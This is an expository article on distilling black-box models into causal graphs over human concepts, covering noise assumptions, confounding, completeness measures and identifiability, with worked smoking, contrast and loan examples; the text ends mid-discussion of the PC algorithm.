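# Distilling black-box models into causal graphs over concepts: noise assumptions and identifiability

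## What a distilled causal graph is and what it can describe

Distilling a black-box model into a causal graph is a technique from explainable AI, the study of how to explain what machine-learning models do. A researcher takes a trained model whose workings are hard to follow and trains a simpler model to imitate it. The simpler model is presented as a readable diagram, with familiar concepts as nodes, arrows for cause and effect, and the original model's output as the last node. An auditor could use such a diagram to examine whether a fraud detector relies on sensible signals. It is harder to decide whether to believe the diagram, partly because an arrow in it can mean several different things.

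In this literature, a black box is a trained model f that maps an input X to an output Ŷ and whose workings people cannot interpret directly. For example, X might be the pixels of a chest X-ray and Ŷ a probability of pneumonia. Even with access to all of the model's several million parameters, a radiologist could not tell from them why one scan scored 0.9 and another 0.2.

Single pixels don't help either, because each contributes almost nothing and the model's output depends on patterns across many of them. So researchers use concepts instead. A concept is a human-understandable property of the input, such as "lung damage visible" or "has a curved beak", which the researcher records as a variable C. The labels usually come from people annotating the data. There are typically one or two orders of magnitude fewer concepts than raw inputs, according to *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues,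 2024), so a causal graph over them is at least conceivable.

A surrogate is a simpler model that reproduces the black box's outputs, and distillation means training it on those outputs instead of the true labels. If a fraud detector gives a legitimate payment a score of 0.87, the surrogate's target for that payment is also 0.87. A good surrogate therefore copies the detector's mistakes too. Fidelity is how closely the two models' outputs match on given inputs. Moreira and colleagues measure it as one minus the mean absolute difference between the two models' scores.

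When the surrogate is a causal model, its graph over the concepts and Ŷ is the distilled graph. Moreira and colleagues built such graphs for a bird classifier and for two fraud detectors trained on a retailer's payments. In one of their fraud graphs, "Suspicious Device" has a strong arrow into the score, and the absence of "Good Customer History" raises the likelihood of several other concepts linked to fraud. Their method takes the graph as an input, from experts or from a separate algorithm, and then fits the strength of each arrow, so the word "distilled" applies more to the strengths than to the arrows.

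### The equations behind the arrows

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For a concept C with direct causes P and noise U, the equation is C = g(P, U). The graph shows which variables appear in which equation. The exogenous noise U stands for everything that affects C but has no node in the graph. Most methods assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent.

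Take a small medical case. A patient's file contains a smoking history and a chest scan. Let S be how much the patient smokes and D how much lung damage the scan shows, both standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. Among the patients in the data,

D = 0.8S + U, with Var(U) = 0.36,

where U is independent of S and covers old infections, air pollution, genes and whatever else harms lungs. (The variances add up: 0.64 from smoking and 0.36 from the rest make 1.) A black box f reads the whole file and returns a risk score, and the score is simply

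Ŷ = D.

The smoking history is in the file but does not affect the score, and the person building a graph for f does not know this.

An intervention, written do(C=c), sets a variable to a value by outside action, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe this as replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. For example, do(D=0) replaces D = 0.8S + U with D = 0. S does not change, because D does not appear in its equation. Under do(S=0), the equation for D stays the same and gives D = U.

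An answer is identifiable if no other answer fits the data and the stated assumptions equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts this idea to explanations of neural networks. The researcher first specifies which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations are allowed, and how error is measured. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error, though explanations that differ only by symmetries declared harmless in advance can count as the same. Because the definition uses expected error, collecting more of the same data cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

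### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest level is association, which covers what an observer can infer about one variable from seeing another. In the smoking case, the correlation between S and Ŷ is 0.8, so patients who smoke one standard deviation more than average score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. This can be true even if the model does not use the smoking history to compute the score.

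The next level is intervention, which concerns what happens to Ŷ if someone sets a variable. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) used simulated data that make the gap between the two levels easy to see. They generated 5,000 images with various combinations of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles, and a yes-or-no response for each image. The probability of a "yes" depends only on vertical bars and circles. It is about 0.38 when an image has neither and 0.98 when it has both.

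Horizontal bars do not affect the response, but the generator makes them rarer where vertical bars are common. The simulation's equations therefore imply that the response is "yes" in about 69 per cent of the images with a horizontal bar and 81 per cent of those without one. The neural network that Sani and colleagues trained on the pixels reached 81 per cent accuracy on 2,000 fresh images, which is roughly the maximum that the randomness in the response allows. Horizontal bars would help predict the output of a network that had learnt the rule, but painting an extra one into an image would not change that output.

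Sani and colleagues use the philosopher James Woodward's standard of explanation, under which a variable helps explain an outcome if some intervention on it would change that outcome. Association cannot meet this standard because it is symmetric. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, even though the correlation is the same in both directions.

Counterfactual questions are harder still, because they concern one particular case and an alternative to what happened. Suppose a patient has S = 1 and D = 1.1, and so a score of 1.1, and we want to know what the score would have been had this patient smoked an average amount, S = 0. Pearl's method has three steps. Abduction recovers the patient's noise, U = 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. Action sets S to 0. Prediction runs the remaining equations with the same noise, which gives D = 0.3 and a score of 0.3. This calculation requires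 the patient's own value of U, and therefore the equations themselves, so an average over patients is not enough.

Moreira and colleagues follow this recipe, except that in the third step they leave the other concepts at their predicted values and recompute only the output. For the same patient, this keeps D at 1.1 and gives a score of 1.1, so the method attributes no effect to smoking. The phrase "had this patient smoked less" could mean either of two questions, one correctly answered by 0.3 and the other by 1.1.

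### One drawing, three claims

Suppose the finished graph is S → D → Ŷ. What has its builder claimed?

The claim could concern world structure, meaning the causal relations among the concepts in the world that produced the data. Then S → D is a statement about lungs, and its truth does not depend on f. As in epidemiology, the evidence for it comes from experiments where they are possible, and otherwise from patient records together with assumptions about what else might cause both smoking and damage. Queries to f provide no evidence for it.

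The graph could instead describe response structure, meaning how the black box's output changes when someone changes a concept in its input. Here, the score does not change when someone rewrites the smoking history in the file, but it moves one for one with the damage when someone alters the scan. The correct graph has a single arrow, D → Ŷ. It has no arrow from S to D because rewriting a patient's history does not alter the scan in the same file. Supporting a graph of this kind requires running f on pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept. Sani and colleagues cite a study that compared a commercial skin-cancer classifier's outputs on the same photographs with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting strongly affected whether the classifier called a lesion cancerous.

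A third kind of graph describes the black box's internal structure, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes and how they depend on one another. Suppose f first computes h₁ = D + S and h₂ = S, and then outputs h₁ − h₂. The output is still D for every patient, but the internal graph has arrows from S to both h₁ and h₂, and from both of these to the output. Three different graphs are therefore correct in this example: one of the world, in which smoking causes damage; one of the model's responses, in which smoking has no effect; and one of the model's internals, in which smoking affects the output along two paths that cancel.

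No collection of inputs and outputs could expose the cancelled terms, since a network that reads only the scan would give the same score on every file. Geiger and colleagues make this point about LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a black box near a single input. LIME gives identical explanations for models that behave identically but have different internals. Its developers present this as an advantage, and it is one for describing response structure, but it also means that LIME can't tell us about internal structure.

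We therefore need to examine the network's internal activations, but observing them is weaker evidence than intervening on them. A probe (a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations) could predict S from h₂ perfectly, even though S has no effect on the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, and its experiments show how large the mismatch can get. Probes recovered the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT at well above chance. They also did so on 100 copies of the network with random weights, and the paper's test could not distinguish any trained layer from the random copies.

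The same paper works through a toy network in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the same yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either node is "yes". Three explanations fit this behaviour with zero error, namely that the network uses A alone, B alone, or both. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and the network is symmetric between them. Forcing A to "yes" makes the output "yes" whatever the input, which rules out "B alone". Forcing B to "yes" rules out "A alone" in the same way, so only "both" remains. In the smoking network, the corresponding test would be to hold h₂ at zero, which would change the score to D + S and reveal the hidden use of smoking.

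Published graphs tend to mix these readings. Moreira and colleagues open with a toy graph for predicting cardiac arrest, in which a low likelihood of smoking lowers cholesterol and raises weight. Those arrows are plausible as physiology but make little sense as a description of how a classifier's score responds to its inputs, since the classifier receives cholesterol and weight as inputs. Yet the graph is meant to explain the score. Sani and colleagues define causes by interventions on the input, so their graph describes response structure. They then value it for capturing some of the predictor's "inner workings", in the hope that a good bird classifier tracks bird anatomy internally. That hope is reasonable, but their procedure doesn't test it. Anyone who combines different kinds of arrows in one graph should at least label them.

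### Do the concepts come before the input or after it?

Part of the confusion comes from two incompatible pictures of how concepts relate to X.

In the generative picture, concepts cause the input and the input causes the output (C → X → Ŷ). Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with CEBaB, a benchmark built on restaurant reviews. The quality of the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise level at a dinner shape the text of a review, and a neural network predicts a rating of one to five stars from that text. One large causal model can represent this whole process. Someone interested only in food can drop every other variable and keep the two-node model "food quality → predicted rating", which is still a true, if coarse, description of the process.

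Changing a concept has a clear meaning here. If the food is better, the diner writes a different review, and the network rates that review. In the smoking case, do(S=s) means that a person smokes a different amount, the lungs respond, the clinic makes a new file, and f scores it. The score changes by 0.8 for each unit of smoking. The drawback is that the arrow combines the concept's effect on the input with the input's effect on the network's output. A weak effect of food on the predicted rating might mean that the network gives little weight to remarks about food, or that diners seldom write any.

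The readout picture reverses the first arrow, because a person or program computes the concepts from the input. For example, an annotator looks at the scan and ticks "lung damage visible". The black box computes its output from the same scan, so X is a common cause of C and Ŷ (C ← X → Ŷ). Sani and colleagues model each concept as an unknown function of the input and noise, C = h(X, ν). They assume that a simpler function of such concepts can approximate the black box, Ŷ = f(X) ≈ g(C₁, …, Cₛ, ε), and that the data record only some of the concepts that g takes as inputs.

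Read literally, the diagram C ← X → Ŷ implies that the intervention do(C=c) cuts the arrow from X to C and leaves Ŷ unchanged. This amounts to overwriting an image's concept label in the annotation column, which changes no pixels and therefore doesn't change the output. Under this reading, no concept ever has an effect on any black box. "Changing C" is undefined until we specify how X changes, and there are many ways to change X.

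An episode that Sani and colleagues retell shows that it matters how a concept is changed. Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, but labelled a similar photograph with a light-skinned person "electronic device". When somebody crudely recoloured the first hand light beige, the label became "monocular". Swapping the photograph and repainting the skin both change the concept "skin colour", but they produced different outputs. The test still revealed worrying behaviour in the service, but "the effect of skin colour on the label" was not one well-defined quantity. Sani and colleagues would like a realistic edit that adds or removes a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and alters only what would physically follow from it.

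Even with that specification, the smoking history can be edited in more than one way. If we change only the smoking history and keep the scan, the score does not change. If we lower the smoking history by one unit and also reduce the visible damage by the resulting 0.8, the score drops by 0.8. The second edit reintroduces the world's causal structure, which the description had left out.

The concepts C and the output Ŷ can be confounded because both depend on X, and X contains a great deal that no annotator wrote down. If the scanner's settings leave a trace in the image, f uses that trace, and clinics with those settings see sicker patients, then damage and score will be correlated for a reason that appears nowhere in the graph. Moreira and colleagues point out that explaining a black box is easier than explaining the world, because X is the only possible cause of Ŷ and no outside factor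 can confound the two. This is right for X and Ŷ, but it does not extend to C and Ŷ. Sani and colleagues accept that C and Ŷ may be confounded and use methods that allow for unmeasured common causes. Moreira and colleagues instead require the concepts to be rich enough to account for the black box's output, and they admit that many tasks will not satisfy this.

The builder in the smoking case has data on smoking (S), damage (D) and the model's score (Ŷ) for a large group of patients, and may train any surrogate on them. Smoking and the score correlate at 0.8, as do smoking and damage. The chain S → D → Ŷ matches how the data arose, and it makes smoking a cause of the score. But changing only the smoking entry in a patient's file does not change the score. Would a distilled graph reveal that the model ignores S?

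## Stating what is assumed about unobserved noise

In the smoking example, a distilled graph can show that the risk model ignores smoking. Suppose the builder fits the score as a weighted sum of smoking and damage. The only weights that reproduce Ŷ = D for every patient are 0 on smoking and 1 on damage, so the graph has no arrow from S to the score.

This works because the builder happened to record the only feature that f uses. A real chest scan contains far more than any annotator writes down, and f may use some of it. A surrogate has to put that remainder into a noise term,

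Ŷ = g(C, ε),

and nearly every causal reading of the graph depends on what the builder assumes about ε.

### Where a deterministic model gets its noise

A trained network is usually deterministic, so a clinic that runs the same scan through f twice gets the same score twice. Some models draw random numbers when they produce an output, but most classifiers and scoring models don't. It is therefore odd to include a noise term in the equation for Ŷ. The U in D = 0.8S + U stands for things outside the file, and these can affect Ŷ only through the file, because f reads nothing else.

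The noise must therefore come from X itself. The input consists of the recorded concepts, C, and everything else, W. Then Ŷ = f(X) = g(C, W), and ε is whatever part of W the model uses. For a scan, ε might include the contrast, the patient's posture, or a hospital's mark in the corner.

If ε is independent of C, then whatever else f uses does not vary with the recorded concepts across the inputs in this data set. Whether this is true is an empirical question that depends on which patients went to which clinic, how technicians set the scanners and what the annotators chose to write down. The answer can therefore differ between hospitals, even for the same network.

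ε also includes annotators' mistakes. Suppose f's score equals the visible damage D, which has variance 1, and a radiologist's recorded grade equals D plus an error with variance 0.25 that is unrelated to D. A regression of the score on the grade has slope 1/1.25 = 0.8, but one extra unit of real damage in the scan raises the score by 1. The score equals the grade minus the error, and the error is correlated with the grade, so the independence assumption fails even though f uses only damage.

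### Why a complete input rules out confounding and a partial one does not

As Moreira and colleagues argue, nothing can confound the full input X with the output Ŷ, because X is the only cause of Ŷ. Sani and colleagues draw the same conclusion. This means that observing an image is equivalent to setting it, since the pixels x fully determine the output f(x), however those pixels came about.

When C replaces X, some variation is left over, because many different scans share the label "lung damage visible" but differ in W. The process that produced the file also produced both C and W, so the two may be related. For C → Ŷ to be unconfounded, either W must have no effect on the output or W must be unrelated to C. Neither condition follows from X being the only cause of Ŷ.

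Moreira and colleagues require that the concepts fully account for the black box's output and that the concepts' noise terms be mutually independent. They equate this independence with causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the variables in the graph.

Causal sufficiency can fail in more than one part of the smoking graph. If poverty makes people both smoke more and breathe worse air, then S and D share an unmeasured cause. Whether they do is a question for epidemiologists and does not depend on f. If f uses a feature of the scan that tends to accompany damage, then D and Ŷ share an unmeasured cause, which might be the clinic. To judge the second case, the builder has to know how the files were produced and which features of them f might use.

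Sani and colleagues expect the concept set to be incomplete, and they illustrate the consequences with their simulated shapes. Circles influence the response and make rectangles more likely, but the researchers deliberately left circles out of the concept set. The simulation's equations imply that, among images with neither kind of bar, the response is "yes" about 60 per cent of the time when there is a rectangle and 55 per cent when there isn't. Rectangles don't affect the response. The rates differ because images with rectangles are more likely to contain circles.

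A method that assumes causal sufficiency would have to draw an arrow from rectangles to the output or misrepresent the association in some other way. The algorithm that Sani and colleagues used allows for unmeasured causes, and it returned a double-headed arrow between rectangles and the output, which denotes a common cause outside the graph. This result correctly ruled out rectangles as a cause of the output and indicated that an important concept was missing, though not which one.

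### Measuring whether the concepts are complete

The condition that the concepts account for the output has a standard measure. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score that compares three accuracies:

completeness = (A_C − A_0) / (A_f − A_0).

Here A_f is the network's accuracy, A_0 is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_C is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone. If A_0 is 50 per cent, A_f is 90 per cent and A_C is 80 per cent, the score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

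Their concepts are directions in one of the network's hidden layers. To find A_C, they train a small network to map an input's concept scores back into that hidden layer and run the original network's remaining layers on the result. They prefer this to training a new classifier from scratch because it keeps the measure tied to the network they want to explain and takes less computation. Moreira and colleagues note that, for a surrogate, the score reduces to how accurately the concepts predict the black box's output.

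In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, removing a single concept drops the completeness score from 1 to 0. The example has m yes-or-no concepts, each an independent fair coin flip, and a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes". All m concepts together determine the output, but if any one is removed, the rest predict it no better than guessing. An annotator who recorded nine of ten such concepts would get the same score as one who recorded none, so a low score gives little guidance on how much is missing.

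If the concepts are not sufficient for the output, the model is probably using information they do not capture, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains. High completeness is much weaker evidence that the concepts capture everything the model uses. Completeness measures prediction, and a concept can predict the output because it is correlated with something the model uses. In the smoking example, smoking history alone accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the score (0.8 squared), although f does not use it at all.

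If completeness is perfect for every possible input, so that f(x) = g(C), then W has no effect, ε vanishes, and the change in g is the effect of changing the concepts. Perfect completeness on a data set guarantees this only for edits that produce the kinds of input already in the data. Suppose one clinic treats all the patients with lung damage and no others, its scanner prints a mark on every image, and f depends only on the mark. The label "damage visible" then predicts the output perfectly in these data, but adding damage to an unmarked scan doesn't change the output. The data contain no unmarked scans that show damage, so the guarantee doesn't cover this edit.

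Moreira and colleagues state that an algorithm that learns arrows from data cannot add missing concepts to the list either, because it only arranges the concepts it receives.

### A clean residual with the wrong slope

Checking whether a fitted surrogate's errors vary with the included concepts can completely fail to detect an omitted one.

Suppose another black box reads image contrast as well as damage, so that

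Ŷ = D + 0.5R,

where R is the contrast of the scan. Both D and R are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Neither causes the other. They have a common cause in the clinic, since clinics with sicker patients also tend to run their scanners at higher contrast. The builder recorded damage and never thought of contrast.

If someone adds one unit of damage to a scan and leaves the contrast alone, the score rises by 1.0. The regression slope is 1.3, because patients with one more unit of damage have, on average, 0.6 more contrast, which adds another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the score. The surrogate therefore overstates the effect of damage by 30 per cent.

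The usual diagnostics look excellent. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.85, of which the regression accounts for 1.3² = 1.69, so R-squared is about 0.91. The residual is

Ŷ − 1.3D = 0.5R − 0.3D,

and its covariance with D is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means full independence. The builder could plot the residuals against damage, or run any test of independence on a million patients, and find nothing wrong.

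The residual differs from the noise in the true equation, which is 0.5R and has a correlation of 0.6 with damage. Regression adds the part of the noise that varies with damage to the slope. The residual is therefore independent of damage whether or not the assumption about the noise was true.

The actual effect of damage could even be zero. Suppose a third black box ignores damage and contrast, and its score depends only on how much medical equipment is visible in the scan. If equipment correlates with damage at about 0.96 and has the right scale, the joint distribution of damage and score is exactly the same as before. The slope is still 1.3 and R-squared is still 0.91, but painting damage into a scan would not change the score.

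To reduce the effect from 1.3 to 1.0, the omitted part of the input would need a correlation of 0.6 with damage. To reduce it to zero, the correlation would have to be 0.96, which would be very high for an unrecorded feature. Someone who knows the clinics can judge which of these is plausible, so I would rather the builder report both correlations than give R-squared to another decimal place.

It is better for the builder to record contrast too, because regression on both concepts then gives slopes of 1.0 and 0.5 with no residual. If that isn't possible, a second data set may help. At a hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random, damage and contrast are uncorrelated and the regression slope is 1.0. The black box is the same at both hospitals, so a change in slope from 1.3 to 1.0 means the surrogate either omits an input or has too simple a formula. The check has no power if damage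 and contrast are equally correlated at every hospital.

The problem is not limited to Gaussian variables. For any black box with a continuous score, each case's score can be ranked among the cases with the same concept values. This rank is uniformly distributed whatever the concept values are, so it is independent of the concepts, and together with them it determines the score. An independent noise term therefore exists for any such black box and any list of concepts. Data can contradict independence only if the builder restricts the form of g, for instance by requiring additive noise. Even then, the data may not contradict it, as the contrast example shows.

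### Average effects and single cases

Independence between the noise and the concepts, if it holds, is enough to get average effects right, but not to determine what would have happened in a particular case.

Two hypothetical models approve or refuse loans. Both read the sex entered in the applicant's file, C (1 for women, 0 for men), and whether the file's reference number is odd or even, U (1 for odd, 0 for even). U is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of sex, and no one recorded it as a concept. One model approves the odd-numbered files, so Ŷ = U. The other approves odd-numbered files from men and even-numbered files from women, so Ŷ = C XOR U, where XOR means "one or the other but not both".

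Each model approves half the men and half the women. If an auditor rewrites the sex entry at random across thousands of files, each model still approves half of each group. The two models have the same distribution of outputs under do(C=0), under do(C=1) and with no intervention. But changing the sex entry reverses every applicant's decision in the XOR model and has no effect in the model that reads only the number.

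The share of decisions that depend on sex could also lie anywhere in between, since a third model could apply the XOR rule to only some of the files. Group statistics cannot determine that share. The general result behind this is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Xia and Bareinboim (2025) cite in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Under this theorem, data from one of Pearl's three levels generally cannot answer questions at a higher level without added assumptions.

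The ambiguity shrinks when the concepts nearly determine the output. Suppose a model approves 95 per cent of files when the auditor enters "man" and 95 per cent when the auditor enters "woman". If a decision depends on sex, the model must refuse the file under one of the two entries. It refuses only 5 per cent of files under each entry, so at most 10 per cent of decisions can depend on sex. In the loan example, the model approves half the files under each entry, so the bound is 100 per cent and rules nothing out.

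Unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions, an auditor can run the same file through a black-box model twice. If the auditor changes the sex entry and leaves the reference number alone, one pair of runs is enough to tell the two loan models apart. This works because the noise is part of the input, so anyone who has the file can hold the noise fixed. The auditor does need access to the model. Sani and colleagues count it as a benefit of their procedure that an auditor needs only the predicted values. That is a benefit for questions about averages, but nobody can tell from records of C and Ŷ alone which loan model a bank was using.

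When rerunning is impossible, the usual substitute is to assume how the noise enters the equation. If the noise adds to the effect of the concepts, each case has only one possible noise value, and the counterfactual follows from it. The calculation for the patient with S = 1 and D = 1.1 recovered U = 0.3 this way. The additive formula was assumed rather than learned from the data, and it excludes the XOR rule in advance.

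### Training the noise terms to be independent

Moreira and colleagues train the concepts' noise terms to be independent rather than merely assuming that they are. A neural network takes the whole input and returns one noise value for each concept. A second network, the discriminator, receives some of these sets of noise values unchanged and others in which each value has been shuffled separately across a batch of cases, which destroys any dependence between the values. If the discriminator cannot tell the original sets from the shuffled ones, the noise terms are close to independent. The better it can tell them apart, the more training penalises the first network.

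This procedure can produce independent noise terms, but they may not be the right ones, and the relevant theory is discouraging. That theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering hidden independent sources from observed mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones in one room. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this recovery is possible.

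In the simplest case, the mixing is linear and the sources are Gaussian. If s₁ and s₂ are independent with equal variance, then so are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, so any rotation of the sources fits the data equally well. With linear mixing, non-Gaussian sources remove this ambiguity, and non-Gaussianity can also help to orient arrows between concepts.

With nonlinear mixing, even that doesn't help. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the model "seriously unidentifiable" when the cases are independent draws with no ordering in time. They credit the result to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen sums up that paper's finding as a "highly non-unique" solution. The ranking trick from the contrast example shows why. If we keep one of any two observed variables as it is and replace the other with its rank among cases that share the first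 one's value, the two results are independent. This works whichever variable we keep, so we cannot tell from independence alone which of these solutions, if any, contains the true sources.

In the smoking data, the true noise terms are S and U = D − 0.8S. But D and S − 0.8D are also independent of each other, so a discriminator would accept either pair. The second pair are the noise terms of a model in which lung damage causes smoking. If the patient with S = 1 and D = 1.1 had smoked an average amount, the damage would have been 0.3 under the true equations but would have stayed at 1.1 under the reversed model.

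Moreira and colleagues take the graph as given, which excludes the reversal. Fixing the graph is still not enough. Compare

D = 0.8S + U and D = 0.8S + sign(S)·U,

where sign(S) is +1 for patients who smoke at least the average amount and −1 for the others. A Gaussian U is symmetric around zero, so flipping its sign for half the patients doesn't alter its distribution. Both equations have the same arrow, the same independent noise and the same data. Our patient has U = 0.3 in both. Had this patient smoked one standard deviation less than average, the damage would have been −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 under one equation and −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1 under the other.

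In the simpler version of Moreira and colleagues' surrogate, each concept's noise is added to the contributions of that concept's causes on a log-odds scale, which rules out such sign flips by assumption. In the more flexible version, the strength of each arrow can depend on the noise terms, which removes most of that protection.

Yes-or-no labels, such as "suspicious device: yes", also don't show how large the noise behind them is. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a computer that simulates a coin by drawing a Gaussian number and reporting heads if it is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A large mean with a lot of noise can therefore give the same chance of heads as a small mean with little noise, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two.

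Moreira and colleagues learn a noise term for each concept but none for the output, because they assume that the concepts are complete. An omitted input such as contrast belongs in the missing output term, which this training does not affect. Independent noise terms for the concepts are therefore no evidence that the output equation is free of confounding.

Extra structure in the data can restore uniqueness. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the hidden sources become identifiable if the data form a suitable kind of time series, or if an additional observed variable changes the sources' distributions enough. Candidates for that variable include the date or merchant in payment records and the clinic in hospital records. The builder would have to show that the chosen variable meets the theorem's conditions, which a discriminator that compares shuffled with unshuffled cases does not check.

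### Concepts that lump different things together

So far the omitted information was a separate feature, like contrast, but it can also be part of a concept. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of nutritionists who might add HDL and LDL cholesterol into one total. LDL raises the rate of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol by ten points depends on which kind rises.

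Most theories of causal abstraction exclude such cases with what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed values may share one coarse value only if they have the same effects on every downstream variable in the coarse model. Human concepts often violate this condition. For example, "lung damage visible" covers both a faint shadow and a collapsed lobe, which any sensible risk model would score differently.

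Xia and Bareinboim's solution, which they call a projected abstraction, keeps the coarse concept and moves the lost detail into the noise. Their main example concerns two insurance companies and three plans. Claims under plans 1 and 3 succeed 90 per cent of the time, and claims under plan 2 only 10 per cent. The company affects the outcome only through the plan it provides. An analyst then merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" and calls plan 3 "expensive".

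The chance that a customer with a cheap plan makes a successful claim depends on the company. At the more reputable company, 40 per cent of all customers have plan 1 and 10 per cent have plan 2, so a cheap plan there is plan 1 with probability 0.8. The chance of a successful claim is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the other company, the proportions are reversed and the chance is 0.26. In the projected abstraction, a new noise term determines which cheap plan the customer gets, and setting the plan to "cheap" means drawing one of the two at the company's usual rate.

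That rate depends on the company, so the new noise term does too. The detailed graph is company → plan → claim, but the coarse graph also needs an arrow from company to claim, even though the company has no further effect on claims once the exact plan is known. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows wherever a merged variable has lost relevant detail. For instance, if the merged variable was a common cause of two others, a double-headed arrow is added between those two because the lost detail still affects both.

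One experiment tested whether the additions matter in practice. In it, a digit influences a coloured image of that digit, the image determines a colour label, and the only concept describing the image is whether its shade is light or dark. A model restricted to the original graph could not learn the right answer with any number of samples. A model with the added arrow kept improving with more data and had lower error than one that used the full images.

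The same thing happens in the smoking example if the annotator records only whether damage is above average. The score is still Ŷ = D, and f ignores the smoking history. Among patients marked "above average", the mean score is about 0.91 for those one standard deviation above the mean in smoking and about 0.28 for those one standard deviation below it. Heavier smokers in that group have worse damage on average, which the yes-or-no label doesn't record. A surrogate fitted to smoking and the coarse label would therefore give smoking a direct arrow into the score. That arrow is correct for a projected abstraction, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the model uses the smoking history.

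Projected abstractions also depend on a convention. Defining "set the plan to cheap" requires choosing how often that means plan 1. Xia and Bareinboim use the existing proportions, given the variable's causes, and acknowledge that other choices are possible. An auditor who edits scans to show "damage" has to make the same choice. An image editor that always paints in a faint shadow will produce a smaller effect than one that copies the range of damage in real patients, but an auditor could truthfully label either result "effect of damage on the score".

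### Which question needs which assumption

The assumptions a builder needs depend on the question. The table lists what each kind of question requires when the builder has only recorded concepts and outputs and can't edit an input and rerun the model. The entries are cumulative only where stated.

| Question | What the builder has to assume | How it fails in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average effect of a concept on the output? | Whatever else f reads does not vary with that concept, once the other recorded concepts that influence both are held fixed | Omitted contrast turns an effect of 1.0 into a slope of 1.3 |
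| Which way does an arrow between two concepts point? | The two concepts have no unmeasured common cause, and something besides independent noise breaks the symmetry, such as non-Gaussian noise or known timing. (Arrows between a concept and Ŷ are easier, since the output cannot cause its own input.) | "Smoking causes damage" and "damage causes smoking" both fit with independent Gaussian noise |
| What would the output have been in this one case? | Everything needed for the average effect, plus a specific form for how the noise enters the equation | Sex affects no loan decision or every loan decision, with identical statistics |
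| How much of an effect passes through another concept? | The average-effect assumption for the cause and for the mediator, no unmeasured common cause of the two, and a mediator recorded finely enough to keep the detail that f uses | With damage recorded only as above or below average, smoking gains a direct arrow into a score that ignores it |

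## Learning the arrows from data

Someone building a causal graph from records of smoking, damage and the score still has to decide which variables to connect and which way each arrow points. Patient data only partly determine these choices. With Gaussian noise, the model in which damage causes smoking fits the data exactly as well as the true model, no matter how many patients there are.

The two models predict different effects of intervening on smoking. If smoking causes damage, do(S=1) raises average damage to 0.8 and increases the score by 0.8. If damage causes smoking, do(S=1) removes the arrow into smoking, so damage and the score don't change. The intervention do(D=1) shifts the score by 1 in both models, because f depends directly on D. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of the arrow between S and D to predict how the scores would change if patients smoked more, but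 not to predict how the score responds to a changed scan.

### Expert knowledge and one free constraint

An expert can choose the arrows without an algorithm by judging, for each pair of concepts, whether one directly affects the other. The builder then checks that the arrows form no loop. This gives a fully directed graph, assuming the expert knows how the concepts affect one another. A lung specialist knows that lung damage doesn't make people smoke, but has no special insight into which parts of the file f uses. This kind of expertise therefore supports arrows between concepts much better than arrows into Ŷ.

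Ŷ causes no concept, and this constraint on the arrows into Ŷ does not have to be learned from the data. Sani and colleagues impose it in all their searches.

The constraint is guaranteed only if the annotator records the concepts without knowing the output. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026), a language model labels each text and annotates its concepts in a single call, with the label requested first. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so the label can influence the concept values that follow. The same problem arises when a radiologist sees the risk score before grading the scan.

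### Searching with independence tests

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one tells us nothing about the other. The PC algorithm builds a graph from tests of this kind:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected line.
2. Delete the line between two variables if they are independent, or independent given some set of the others, and keep a note of that set.
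3. Wherever A and C both have a line to B but none to each other, check whether B was in the set that separated them. If it wasn't, draw A → B ← C. This pattern is a collider.
4. Orient any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

In the smoking data, S and Ŷ are correlated but independent given D, so PC deletes the line between them. D is in the separating set, so it isn't a collider. Three graphs remain: S → D → Ŷ, S ← D → Ŷ and S ← D ← Ŷ.

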